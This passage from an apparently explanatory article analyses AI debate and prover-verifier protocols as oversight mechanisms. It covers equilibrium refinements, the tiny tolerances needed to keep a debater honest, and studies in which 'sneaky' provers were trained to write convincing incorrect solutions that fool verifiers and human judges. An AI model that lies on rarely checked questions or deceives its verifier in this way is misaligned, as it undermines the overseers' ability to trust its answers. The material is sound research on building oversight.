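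Bob doesn't know the truth about any step, but Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth, and she earns money only when she can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists for any given Alice. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If a test that draws on Alice's abilities can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to defeat that test, repeating this until every such test has only a tiny advantage.

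Nobody can actually run this procedure, since each shift requires the true answers. But it needs only a limited number of shifts, and this limits how large the finished Bob has to be. The bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^81 for the 90 studies. The theorem is therefore informative only if Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time. (Her arguments can still be stable. If a claim rests on a majority of three studies and all three support it, rho is 1.5.)

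### The theorem and its margin

The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/rho^(d+1) against every Bob, however much computation he uses, if she can answer the question and every subclaim in her breakdown correctly and her arguments are rho-stable. If an Alice answers only a share s of questions correctly, some Bob of limited size holds her average payoff below s/rho^(d+1) plus a small margin, whether or not her arguments are stable.

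Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive their equilibrium result from these two bounds. The unit of payoff here is 1/rho^(d+1), the most Alice can earn for her answer, and epsilon is a small share, such as 1%.

- The assumptions about knowledge and stability may each fail on a share epsilon of questions, so an honest Alice secures at least 1 − 2 × epsilon.
- An Alice who is wrong on a share w of questions gets at most 1 − w, plus epsilon for the margin in the theorem, plus epsilon because Bob's reply may fall short of his best by that much.
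- She may be forgoing at most epsilon compared with honesty, so 1 − w + 2 × epsilon is at least 1 − 3 × epsilon.

Hence w is at most 5 × epsilon. For Alice to be wrong on at most 5% of questions, epsilon must be 1%, and each player must be within 1% of a unit of its best payoff. With rho at 4 and a depth of 5, a unit is 1/4096, so the tolerance is

0.01 / 4^6 ≈ 0.0000024,

or 2.4 in a million, in a game where a single bet can win or lose almost 1.

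At a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem excludes nothing, even though that tolerance looked strict for the average debate. Alice's whole reward for answering correctly is 0.00024, so she could answer every question incorrectly and still be well within 0.01 of her best payoff.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded by looking at Alice's average payoff. But the average payoff of an Alice who is right 95% of the time is only about 0.000012 lower than that of one who is always right. If payoffs vary by about 1 from debate to debate, it takes 6.7 billion debates to reduce the standard error to the size of that difference. It takes fewer if Bob's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1 and correct, because his payoffs then vary less. Multiplying every payoff by 4,096 wouldn't help, since the noise from the last round would grow by the same factor.

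The margin is small because the chance of tracing a lie by guesswork shrinks with each level, which is also why rarely reached branches are a problem. When Alice lies about a two-thirds majority, at least a quarter of the subclaims she relies on are false. If exactly a quarter are false at each level, someone guessing has a 1/4 chance of picking a false one each time and a 1/1024 chance of doing so five levels in a row. For trembles, the tolerance had to be below the target loss times t^d, where t was the probability of each forced mistake. Here 1/rho replaces t, with one extra factor for Alice's first answer.

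This is still a big improvement on the original recursive debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if Bob picks one of q subclaims at random at each of d levels, and only one path leads to the flaw, he catches it on average once in q^d debates. With 90 subclaims and five levels, that is once in 5.9 billion debates.

### The refinement inside the definition

The theorem concerns approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define such an equilibrium to include a single strategy for Alice and a reply by Bob to *every* strategy she could have chosen. Each reply must come close to the best he could do against that strategy.

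This is subgame perfection in a larger game, where Alice first commits to a complete strategy and Bob sees it before choosing his own. Every possible commitment starts a subgame, and the definition requires near-optimal play in all of them, with Bob's loss measured after Alice commits. Bob's strategy must therefore include a near-optimal reply to an Alice who always lies, even if the actual Alice never does.

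But the definition refines only Bob's replies to Alice's whole strategies. After she commits to one, his payoff is still averaged over all questions, so a rare question counts for little. With a tolerance of 0.01, he can still let half of the lies pass if she commits to lying every time on the rare medicine question. If she commits to honesty, his reply can include any plan for responding to a lie.

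Training produces one Bob, not a reply to every possible Alice. But the proof uses only Bob's replies to the Alice who actually plays and to the honest Alice. His reply to the honest Alice doesn't have to be good, because she secures her minimum against any Bob, including one that has never trained against her.

The same calculation works without the Stackelberg requirement, for an ordinary epsilon-Nash equilibrium. The trained Bob is close to his best payoff against the trained Alice, which gives the upper bound on her payoff. Alice can't gain more than the tolerance by switching to honesty while the trained Bob stays fixed, which gives the lower bound. These are the same two inequalities as before, so she is again wrong on at most 5 × epsilon of the questions. Prover-estimator debate needs a very exact equilibrium, but its average guarantee doesn't need a refinement of Nash equilibrium.

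Brown-Cohen and colleagues have another reason to let Alice lead. Bob's circuit uses hers, so they can construct a small Bob only once Alice is fixed. Having a leader also guarantees a solution when each debater has to be one of finitely many deterministic programs. Without a leader, there may be no pair of programs in which neither debater can improve by switching, as in Matching Pennies. If Alice could randomise over programs, a Nash equilibrium would exist, but they would have to construct a small Bob who does well against the whole mixture.

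### Alice has to police Bob

Training can still have trouble staying at a Stackelberg solution. Suppose Alice is honest and Bob has learned to reply to her. His estimates may be poor for subclaims that an honest Alice never raises. If she tried an unusual way of splitting a claim, she might find a subclaim about which he is predictably wrong. In the last round, an error of one part in 4,096 is worth as much to her as her whole reward for a correct answer. The Stackelberg game removes this incentive because Bob would adjust to her new strategy before the debate starts, but in training Alice improves against the current Bob, who has not yet adjusted.

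Alice can exploit Bob in this way without giving a false answer. Under the rules, her answer affects only her first payment, which she maximises by giving the answer Bob considers more likely. So she has a reason to be truthful as long as Bob's first estimate favours the correct answer. Bob forms that estimate whether or not Alice is about to lie, so this part of his play is always on the path for questions that training covers.

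The idle plans now belong to Alice. Bob's first estimate stays accurate because she would punish a false one by betting in the right direction and following the subclaim about which he is most wrong. If his estimates are all correct, she can lose these skills without lowering her payoff. Suppose she punishes a false first estimate with probability f and otherwise declines every bet. At a depth of 5, Bob gains 1/4096 by giving a true answer a probability of 0, and he loses at least f/1024. An exact Nash equilibrium therefore requires f to be at least 1/4, but a 0.01-Nash equilibrium doesn't require her to punish anything.

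To stay near a Stackelberg equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has almost finished adapting to her. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models at a five-to-one ratio and did not get truthful reasoning. The schedule keeps Bob prepared for the current Alice, but it gives Alice no practice against a Bob who has started to make false estimates.

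### Choosing subclaims by weight

Li and colleagues remove the estimates and the bets. Their protocol, published in October 2026, covers the same class of stable arguments, but the debate ends in a plain win or loss:

1. Alice answers the question and splits it into subclaims, and she states whether each subclaim is true. By the fixed rule, these statements must add up to her answer, or she loses.
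2. Bob computes how sensitive the argument is. If the result is above rho, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using weights from the same computation, and Alice splits it in turn.
4. After d splits, the judge checks the last subclaim. Alice wins if her statement about it is correct.

Bob finds the weights by solving a linear program. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more and makes the sum of all weights as small as possible, while ensuring that any set of subclaims has a total weight of at least 1 if reversing Alice's statements about them would overturn the claim. The smallest possible sum is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, which equals the smallest rho for which the argument is rho-stable.

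If Alice says that 60 of 90 studies support a claim, every set that could overturn it contains at least 15 of the 60. A weight of 1/15 on each of the 60 studies is enough, and the weights add up to 4. Bob then picks one of the 60 at random.

The best weights are often unequal. Suppose a claim depends on a large trial and at least one of two small studies being sound, and Alice says that all three are. The claim is overturned if she is wrong about the trial or about both small studies. The trial gets a weight of 1 and each small study a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2, so Bob checks the trial half the time and each small study a quarter of the time. If Alice's errors overturn the claim, he has at least an even chance of finding one. If he chose uniformly, he would find a flawed trial only a third of the time.

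The proof that this works is short. If Alice's answer is false but her statements add up to it, at least one statement is false. Correcting all of her false statements would overturn the answer, so together these subclaims form one of the sets in the linear program, and their total weight is at least 1. All weights together add up to at most rho. Bob therefore picks a false statement with probability at least 1/rho, and the next level starts with a false claim again. After d levels, the judge catches the lie with probability at least

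rho^(−d),

whatever Alice does.

With rho at 4 and a depth of 5, this is 1/1024. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single defeat. Catching a lie with 99% probability takes 4,714 runs, the smallest N for which (1 − 1/1024)^N ≤ 0.01.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only consult human judgement as a black box. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of subclaims and Bob is honest and helps, while Alice may say anything. If the checker consults human judgement at most m times and every level has a sensitivity of at least rho, there is some set of final subclaims that it examines with probability at most m × rho^(−d), and the right answer would change if the truth about exactly those subclaims were different. The checker would usually not notice the difference. For 99% reliability it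 needs at least 0.98 × rho^d judgements, or 1,004 in the example.

The table compares both protocols for several kinds of argument.

| Rho | Depth | Prover-estimator tolerance for at most 5% wrong answers | Guaranteed chance that one weighted run catches a lie | Weighted runs for 99% detection | Fewest judgements for 99% by any black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.00088 | 1 in 7.6 | 33 | 8 |
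| 2 | 5 | 0.00016 | 1 in 32 | 146 | 32 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0000024 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 | 1,004 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.00000001 | 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 | 98,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0000000024 | 1 in 1 million | about 4.8 million | about 1 million |

The lower bound implies that subgame perfection can't make a single check more likely to find the flawed branch when nobody can recognise a false subclaim without a human judgement. The branch is then hard to reach whatever the players' incentives are. The bound covers judgements that Bob obtains as well as those the judge makes. The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues would consult the judge only once, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree themselves. A Bob who has learned to recognise false subclaims on his own could do better than the bound, and Li and colleagues leave open how a protocol might use that ability.

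### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues claim that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice, this holds on any question for which she knows a stable argument and all the answers in it, because she then wins every run against every Bob.

It fails when the truth has only an unstable argument. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim and a majority settles it, the honest answer is "yes". But with rho at 4, Alice loses at once by giving that answer, because the sensitivity is 50. If she falsely says that 66 papers don't support the claim, 17 of those statements are lies, but the sensitivity is only 66/17, or about 3.9, so the argument passes Bob's check. Bob then picks a lie with probability 17/66, so in a debate with one split, Alice wins 74% of the time by lying and never by being honest. Sixteen runs bring her chance of winning with the lie below 1%, which protects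 the judge from accepting it but still doesn't give Alice a reason to tell the truth.

Bob's prescribed strategy, picking subclaims by weight, guarantees him only a minimum chance of winning. If he can see which subclaims are false, he can win a run for certain by following the lie, whereas by picking by weight he might catch it only once in 1,024 runs. Picking by weight is therefore not a dominant strategy in a single run. It becomes nearly dominant with repetition, because after 4,714 runs it gives Bob at least a 99% chance of winning, so no other strategy could add more than one percentage point.

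Repetition also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If the judge wrongly rejects one true statement in 1,000, an honest Alice has about a 99% chance of losing at least one of the 4,714 runs. Her risk stays below 1% only if the judge errs no more than about twice in a million checks, which is nearly the same as the training tolerance of prover-estimator debate. The judge could instead compare Alice's loss rate with the 1 in 1,024 expected of a liar, but this works only if the judge's error rate is clearly below 1 in 1,024.

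Bob's guarantee holds in every branch and doesn't rely on an equilibrium. The chance of 1/rho at each level applies after any earlier moves by Alice, however unlikely. So if Bob always carries out the prescribed computation, the guarantee needs no separate assumption about what he would do after a lie that Alice never tells.

This is true of a Bob who follows a program, but not necessarily of one who learns. Against an honest Alice, Bob loses every run whatever he picks, so his payoff gives him no reason to keep using the right weights. He could start always picking the first subclaim without lowering his payoff, and honesty would then tie with an unpunished lie again. The simplest remedy is not to train Bob, because his task consists of a linear program and a random draw, and the judge's software could do both.

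In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replace the second debater with spot checks. They consider computations whose result doesn't change when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. A spot check that treats all 90 studies alike finds a lie with probability at least 1/6, compared with 1/4 using Bob's weights. Their protocols also require everyone to fix the whole computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build the argument as the debate proceeds.

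With a fixed Bob, only Alice learns, and the required exactness depends on whether she trains on single runs or whole debates. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a lie may lower her payoff in a single run by only 2/1024. To keep lies to 5% of questions, her average payoff must then be within about 0.0001 of the best possible. This tolerance is about forty times looser than the one for prover-estimator debate, but still strict. A designer can loosen it further by treating each question as one debate of many runs. With 4,714 runs, a lie lowers her payoff by at least 1.98, so a tolerance of 0.01 limits lies to about 0.5% of questions.

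Li and colleagues expect dominant-strategy equilibria to be much easier to train than Stackelberg equilibria, but they report no training experiments. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object more generally that a winning strategy can exist without a learner being able to find it. They model debaters who must infer from verdicts how the judge decides. In some of these problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also construct problems in which the best deterministic learner makes m mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to m × k when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, mistakes grow roughly in line with k.

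The guarantee that honesty earns a higher payoff on each individual question also weakens in training, because a learner's payoff is an average over questions. Lying about a rare question barely lowers Alice's average payoff, even when 4,714 runs are almost certain to expose the lie.

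## Do prover-verifier protocols need a stronger equilibrium than Nash?

In a zero-sum debate where honesty has a strictly higher payoff than lying, an exact Nash equilibrium is enough to make the first answer honest. That argument doesn't work for a prover and a verifier. Both gain from a correct "yes", so they can get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for both. Some prover-verifier protocols therefore need more than Nash, but they often need something other than subgame perfection or trembles.

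### Who commits first

Anil and colleagues studied this in 2021 for the game in which a prover points to a blue plus. They varied the order in which the players commit to their strategies and when both players learn the *instance*, the particular image and its correct label. This gives eight versions of the game. For each, they asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol. An honesty guarantee requires the second property.

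| Order of events | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players commit at once, then the instance | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | The prover hides what it knows |
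| The four orders in which the instance comes before the verifier commits | No | No | The verifier needs no protocol |

If the verifier sees the image before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always say yes" when the image has a plus and "always say no" when it doesn't. It then classifies this image correctly but has no method for checking the next one.

When the prover commits first, the game's scoring rewards it for revealing as little as possible. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the images contain a plus and the verifier can't find it unaided. If the prover commits to pointing out every plus, the verifier can give "yes" a probability of 0 on the other half, which makes the prover's loss on those images infinite. If the prover commits to sending meaningless coordinates, the verifier gives "yes" a probability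 of 1/2 on every image, and the loss is only log 2, about 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

A verifier that leads can commit to checking whatever spot the prover names. The prover's best reply is then to name the spot with the plus whenever there is one, so the verifier makes no mistakes. Any commitment that allows mistakes is worse for the verifier, so the verifier makes no mistakes in any Stackelberg equilibrium.

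Anil and colleagues also prove that every Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Letting the verifier lead therefore rules out some Nash equilibria, as a refinement does.

### A verifier that doesn't listen

A numerical example illustrates the bad Nash equilibrium. Suppose an image has 100 spots, half of all images contain one plus at a random spot, and the verifier can look at only one spot before it answers. The verifier gets 1 for a correct answer, and the prover gets 1 if the verifier answers "yes". If the prover points to the plus and the verifier looks there, the verifier is always right.

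Now suppose the prover names a spot at random, and the verifier always looks at the top left corner. The verifier says "yes" if it sees a plus there and "no" otherwise, which makes it right 50.5% of the time. This is an exact Nash equilibrium. The prover can't gain by pointing correctly, because the verifier ignores the message, and the verifier can't gain by looking where the prover points, because a random spot is no better than the corner.

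Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium. The verifier doesn't know which image was randomly drawn, so the only subgame is the whole game. Sequential equilibrium doesn't rule it out either. The prover sends every possible message with positive probability, so every message is on the equilibrium path and Bayes' rule determines all of the verifier's beliefs.

Requiring the equilibrium to survive trembles, or random mistakes, need not rule it out. If the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the prover's message, the prover still gains nothing by pointing correctly, so the equilibrium survives mistakes of any size. It would collapse if the verifier sometimes looked where the prover points by mistake, because the prover would then gain by pointing correctly and the verifier would gain by following. But an equilibrium has to survive only one kind of tremble to count as trembling-hand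 perfect, so this one qualifies.

The two players stay here because each already plays as well as possible given what the other does, and they would have to change together to do better. A verifier that commits first solves this coordination problem because the prover only has to adapt to it.

Training may also escape the corner without any such rule. The prover loses nothing by pointing correctly, so it may drift into it. If it points correctly to one plus in ten, a verifier that follows it finds 10.9% of the pluses, compared with 1% in the corner. Anil and colleagues analysed a small version of their game, in which the prover sees a single bit and is rewarded when the verifier guesses 1. The prover can't send "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can always send a blank. They showed that gradient descent finds the good protocol in this game even when both players learn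 at once. For versions in which the verifier leads, they proved convergence only from nearby starting points.

### Training on false proofs

A verifier that meets only honest provers gets no training in rejecting false claims. In Anil and colleagues' tests, verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Verifiers trained with a prover that always argues for "yes" resisted deception, even when the experimenters froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly to fool it. Such a prover, like Alice in doubly-efficient debate, regularly has to defend false claims, so the verifier keeps getting trained to reject them.

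Language models that solve mathematics problems don't supply false solutions so regularly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, therefore prompted one model to play two roles. The *helpful* prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the *sneaky* prover for incorrect solutions that also convinced it. In their theoretical game, the sneaky prover writes half of the solutions the verifier sees, so a verifier that can't spot errors does badly.

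Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem that matches the 2021 theorem. If the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. They acknowledge that language models are random and can represent only some mappings, and that nobody can guarantee finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. They look for "an approximate local equilibrium" in practice.

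They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics in several rounds. In each round a fresh verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all earlier provers, and the prover then trained against it. A round ended when the sneaky prover's false solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Each verifier was therefore eventually fooled by the prover trained against it, which could not happen in the theorem's equilibrium, but later verifiers took longer to fool. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every separate attack for 8,000 training steps from the second round onwards, while those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until a few rounds later.

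The theorem was a poor guide to choosing rewards. It assumes that a solution fitting the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The reward that worked best violated this assumption by giving −1 to every solution the verifier scored below average, whether or not it fit the role. With a reward that satisfied the assumption, training went worse, and the sneaky prover didn't consistently need more steps to win as the rounds went on.

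Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds of training, the human judges became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, though the sneaky prover result came from a pilot study with design flaws. Soundness with a small verifier therefore doesn't guarantee soundness with a human.

The helpful prover became easier to check but solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the difference at 60% against 80%. They separate the two tasks by training a *solver* only for correctness and a *translator* to rewrite its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. They prove that in the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria of their game, and only there, the translator keeps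 the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. In their experiment, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy, the translator kept 56.9%, and the prover in their version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. They suspect that the ordinary prover may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

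The mix of old and new false proofs also determines which ones become rare. Kirchner and colleagues gave each earlier round the same weight, but Kim and Lee doubled the weight from one round to the next. After six rounds of doubling, only one in 63 of the proofs the verifier trains on would come from the first round, so forgetting how to reject those proofs would raise its training loss only slightly.

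Other work supports the need for an adversary. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses a simplified game in which helpful and sneaky searchers bring evidence to a generator, which sets a threshold for accepting it. Without the sneaky searcher, that threshold falls to zero in equilibrium.

An adversary is not always enough, because a verifier's own errors can lead to branches that were absent from its training. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a verifier that accepts or rejects reasoning steps one at a time and has learned by imitating a perfect verifier. If the imitator wrongly rejects a step, the generator then proposes steps that never came up in training, and the imitator may accept a false one. A verifier that learns from the consequences of its own verdicts can avoid this, and in the same construction it accepts at most one false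 step.

Prover-verifier protocols can also fail for reasons unrelated to equilibrium. *Trust but Verify* (2026) ran a prover-verifier dialogue between language models without further training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected, because the verifier lacked the knowledge to check them.

### Counting the worst question instead of the average

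All these training games average the verifier's loss over questions, so they share debate's weakness on rare ones. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, change what the players try to minimise. Their verifier's loss is the sum of two numbers:

- its probability of error on the true claim that it handles worst, and
- its probability of error on the false claim that it handles worst.

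The prover wants the number for true claims to be small and the number for false claims to be large. In this game, they prove, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. A protocol is *valid* here if its completeness error and its soundness error add up to less than 1. (They also show that the theorem from 2021 relies on restrictive assumptions about the strategies available, and that its conclusion can fail without them.)

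Suppose some protocol never errs, and each player may fall short of its best by 0.01. Against the verifier from that protocol, no proof of a false claim succeeds, and a near-best prover fails to prove a true one with probability at most 0.01. The verifier could therefore keep its loss to 0.01 by using that strategy. Since it may do 0.01 worse than its best, its loss is at most 0.02 even against the strongest attack, so it errs at most 2% of the time on every question, including one that comes up once in a million times. With an average loss, the same tolerance would allow it to get that rare question wrong every time.

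Training minimises the average loss on a sample, which also controls the worst-case loss only if the problem is regular enough. Hammond and Adam-Day note that this condition doesn't always hold. An adversary that searches for the worst inputs, if one is available, could replace the sample.

Hammond and Adam-Day used ordinary training in their own experiments. GPT-4o played the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini played the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its specification. As a rough measure of the verifier's worst-case performance, they counted the programs it judged wrongly in all ten attempts. Most protocols produced fewer such programs than a verifier working alone, and the version with two provers produced the fewest. Average accuracy improved by around 11% in their two best protocols.

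### Paying a prover to inform on another

Another line of work, which predates the neural games, has the verifier pay the provers. In a *rational proof*, the provers maximise their payment and are neither honest nor malicious. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) extends this to several provers who each care only about their own payment, two of whom are named Merlin and Megan.

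In their introductory example, the question is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that every line joins two points of different colours. Merlin answers first, and if he says "yes" he must send a colouring. The verifier is too weak to read it all, so it asks Megan whether the colouring is valid. If she says it isn't, she must name a line whose ends have the same colour, and the verifier checks that line.

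| What happens | Merlin gets | Megan gets |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin says "no" | $1 | not asked |
| Merlin sends a colouring and Megan approves it | $2 | $1 |
| Megan objects and is right | $0 | $2 |
| Megan objects and is wrong | $2 | $0 |

Chen and colleagues solve this game by working backwards from Megan's move, which gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but Nash equilibrium is enough to get the right answer here. If a valid colouring exists, Merlin gets $2 by sending it, whatever Megan does, so he never says "no", which would earn him only $1. If none exists and he sends a false one with positive probability, Megan's decision is on the equilibrium path, so she must make her best response, which is to expose him. He then gets nothing, so he would do better to say "no" and get $1.

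As in the medicine debate, subgame perfection affects only how Megan would respond to lies that Merlin doesn't tell. Nash equilibrium requires her to be ready to expose each false colouring at least half the time, whereas subgame perfection requires her to expose it every time.

The result also survives small errors. Suppose there is no valid colouring, Merlin lies with probability q, and Megan misses a share m of his lies. On average, she loses q × m dollars, and he loses q × (1 − 2m) dollars compared with being honest. If neither loss exceeds epsilon, q is at most 3 × epsilon, a limit reached when m is 1/3. With an epsilon of one cent, Merlin lies at most 3% of the time. Like all of Chen and colleagues' guarantees, this one applies to a particular network, not to an average over many networks.

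### When both provers give up

A second protocol in the same paper does go wrong. It handles NEXP, the class of problems in which a correct "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. No verifier could read such a proof. But two provers who can't talk to each other can convince it that the proof exists by answering a few random questions about it consistently. If the claim is true, good provers always pass this test. If it is false, they pass with probability at most 1/3. The protocol has three steps:

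1. Merlin says "yes" or "no", and the verifier adopts his answer.
2. If he said "no", each prover gets 1/2 and the game ends.
3. If he said "yes", the verifier tests both provers. Each gets 1 if they pass and −1 if they fail.

Nash equilibrium rules out a wrong "yes", because that answer would earn Merlin at most 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, even with Megan's full help, while "no" earns him 1/2.

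Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out a wrong "no". Suppose the claim is true, but both provers, Merlin and Megan, plan to send a blank reply if the verifier tests them, and one blank is enough to fail the test. Merlin says "no" and each prover gets 1/2. If he said "yes", Megan's blank would make them fail however well he answered, and he would get −1. Megan can't gain by changing her plan, because the test never takes place. So the wrong "no" is an exact Nash equilibrium, supported by the provers' plans to send blanks in a round that they never reach.

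Subgame perfection does not rule out this failure, because the test is a subgame and two blanks are a Nash equilibrium within it. If Megan sends a blank, Merlin earns −1 whatever he sends, so he gains nothing by sending something else. The same is true for Megan if Merlin sends a blank.

Chen and colleagues start from *strong sequential equilibrium*, which is stricter than ordinary sequential equilibrium. It requires a player at an unreached information set to play a best response whatever the player believes about how play got there. Equivalently, the player's plan must be the best one at every node in the set. Checking whether given strategies meet this condition takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, whereas deciding whether they belong to an ordinary sequential equilibrium is NP-hard.

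Some games, however, have no such equilibrium. One is the medicine debate in which Bob can't see which subclaim is false. He should challenge whichever one is false, so no single plan for responding to a lie is best at both nodes. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation because they can design their own games so that beliefs don't matter.

The two blanks pass even this strict test, because each one makes the other player's reply irrelevant, whatever Merlin believes about the questions Megan received. The strongest form of sequential rationality therefore still allows a wrong answer.

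Trembles remove the blank-answer equilibrium, because if Megan occasionally answered well by mistake, Merlin could gain by answering well himself. But they leave similar equilibria in place. Suppose, in a simplified version of the test, that the provers always pass if both answer from a correct proof, pass half the time if both answer from the same flawed proof, and fail if they use different proofs. If both use the flawed proof, each expects 0 from the test and would get −1 by switching alone. Both strictly prefer not to switch, so small trembles change nothing. Merlin then prefers the safe 1/2 for saying "no" to the 0 he expects from the test.

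Chen and colleagues therefore add a condition called *dominance*. They apply it to *subforms*, which are parts of the game that can begin at a single node or at an information set and that split no information set. In the smallest subforms, they keep a strong sequential equilibrium only if it gives every prover who acts there at least as much as any other such equilibrium does. They then move to larger subforms, comparing only the equilibria that met the condition in the smaller ones. In the NEXP protocol, answering from a correct proof gives both provers 1 in the test, so dominance rules out the blanks and the flawed proof. Merlin then expects 1 for "yes" and 1/2 for "no", so he truthfully answers "yes".

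So this protocol needs dominance as well as sequential rationality. Unlike the other refinements, dominance is an assumption about how well the provers coordinate, and it can fail even when each prover is playing as well as it can alone. The assumption is reasonable for two service providers who can agree on a method before the protocol starts. It is harder to justify for two systems that learn separately, since neither takes the test as long as Merlin says "no".

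### What a wrong answer must cost

These results assume that provers respond to any loss, however small. To allow for provers who ignore small ones, Chen and colleagues define a *utility gap*. A protocol has an alpha-utility gap if every set of strategies that produces a wrong answer makes some prover lose more than 1/alpha, so a larger alpha means a weaker guarantee. The loss must occur in a subform that play reaches under those strategies, and is measured against what the prover would get if everyone in that subform played the dominant equilibrium.

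The colouring example shows why the definition lets the loss fall on different provers. If Merlin sends a false colouring and Megan exposes it, he loses $1 compared with saying "no". If she lets it pass, she loses at least $1 at a decision that play has reached.

In the NEXP protocol, a wrong "yes" lowers Merlin's expected reward by at least 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Chen and colleagues use this figure for all wrong answers, but a wrong "no" lowers each prover's reward by only 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Alpha therefore has to be slightly above 2, not the 6/5 they state. Alpha is still a constant, so the correction doesn't affect their general results.

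The definition measures the loss in the prover's total expected payment, so it accounts for how likely play is to reach each subform. Payments range from −1 to 1, so a prover can lose at most 2p in a subform that play reaches with probability p. The loss can exceed 1/alpha only if p is greater than 1/(2 × alpha). With an alpha of 3, a wrong answer must reduce some prover's payment in a subform that play reaches with probability greater than 1/6. A protocol with a small alpha therefore can't rely on punishments in rarely reached branches.

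The utility gap only partly solves the problem of epsilon-equilibria. Its definition lets all the provers in a subform switch together, but an epsilon-Nash equilibrium depends only on what each prover can gain by switching alone. The two blanks form an exact Nash equilibrium with a wrong answer, because neither prover can gain by switching alone, even though the protocol has a constant utility gap. The gap protects the verifier against provers who ignore small gains, provided that they would otherwise find the dominant equilibrium.

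The gap shrinks as computations get longer. Suppose a program asks 100 NEXP questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Merlin supplies all 100 answers and the final result, and the verifier reruns the program with them to check that they are consistent. It then picks one question at random and asks two other provers, using the protocol with payments of 1/2, 1 and −1. If the computation is consistent, Merlin gets 1 when his answer to that question matches theirs and 0 otherwise.

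One false answer by Merlin lowers his expected payment by 1/100. If the other two wrongly say "no" to one question, each loses 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows either mistake. But these losses shrink in inverse proportion to the number of questions, which is much slower than in the debate protocols, where losses shrink exponentially with depth.

Dominance matters here even for questions the verifier never asks. If the other two provers would wrongly answer "no" to some question, Merlin earns more by repeating their mistake than by correcting it. That question may come up only after he has answered an earlier one truthfully, so his honesty can depend on how well the others would answer questions that his current strategy prevents the verifier from asking.

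A protocol with an exponentially large alpha can be correct in theory but useless in practice. Chen and colleagues show this with a verifier that asks one prover how it would respond to a randomly chosen history of messages. The verifier then gets the full transcript from the other prover. The payment depends on the answers only if the random history matches the real one, which for a history of 100 bits happens less than once in 10^30 runs. Perfectly rational provers would still answer honestly because of this tiny chance, but any real prover could ignore it.

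The size of the gap also determines how hard a problem the verifier can solve. Chen and colleagues identify the exact class of solvable problems for each gap size and compare it with an earlier result for provers who cooperate to maximise their total payment.

| Growth of alpha with the length of the question | Provers who each maximise their own payment | Cooperating provers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Polynomial-time programs that ask a fixed number of NEXP questions (P^NEXP[O(1)]) | The same class |
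| Polynomial | Polynomial-time programs that ask NEXP questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers (P^NEXP) | The same programs, but with all questions fixed in advance |
| Exponential | Exponential-time programs that ask NEXP questions of polynomial length (EXP^poly-NEXP) | The same class |

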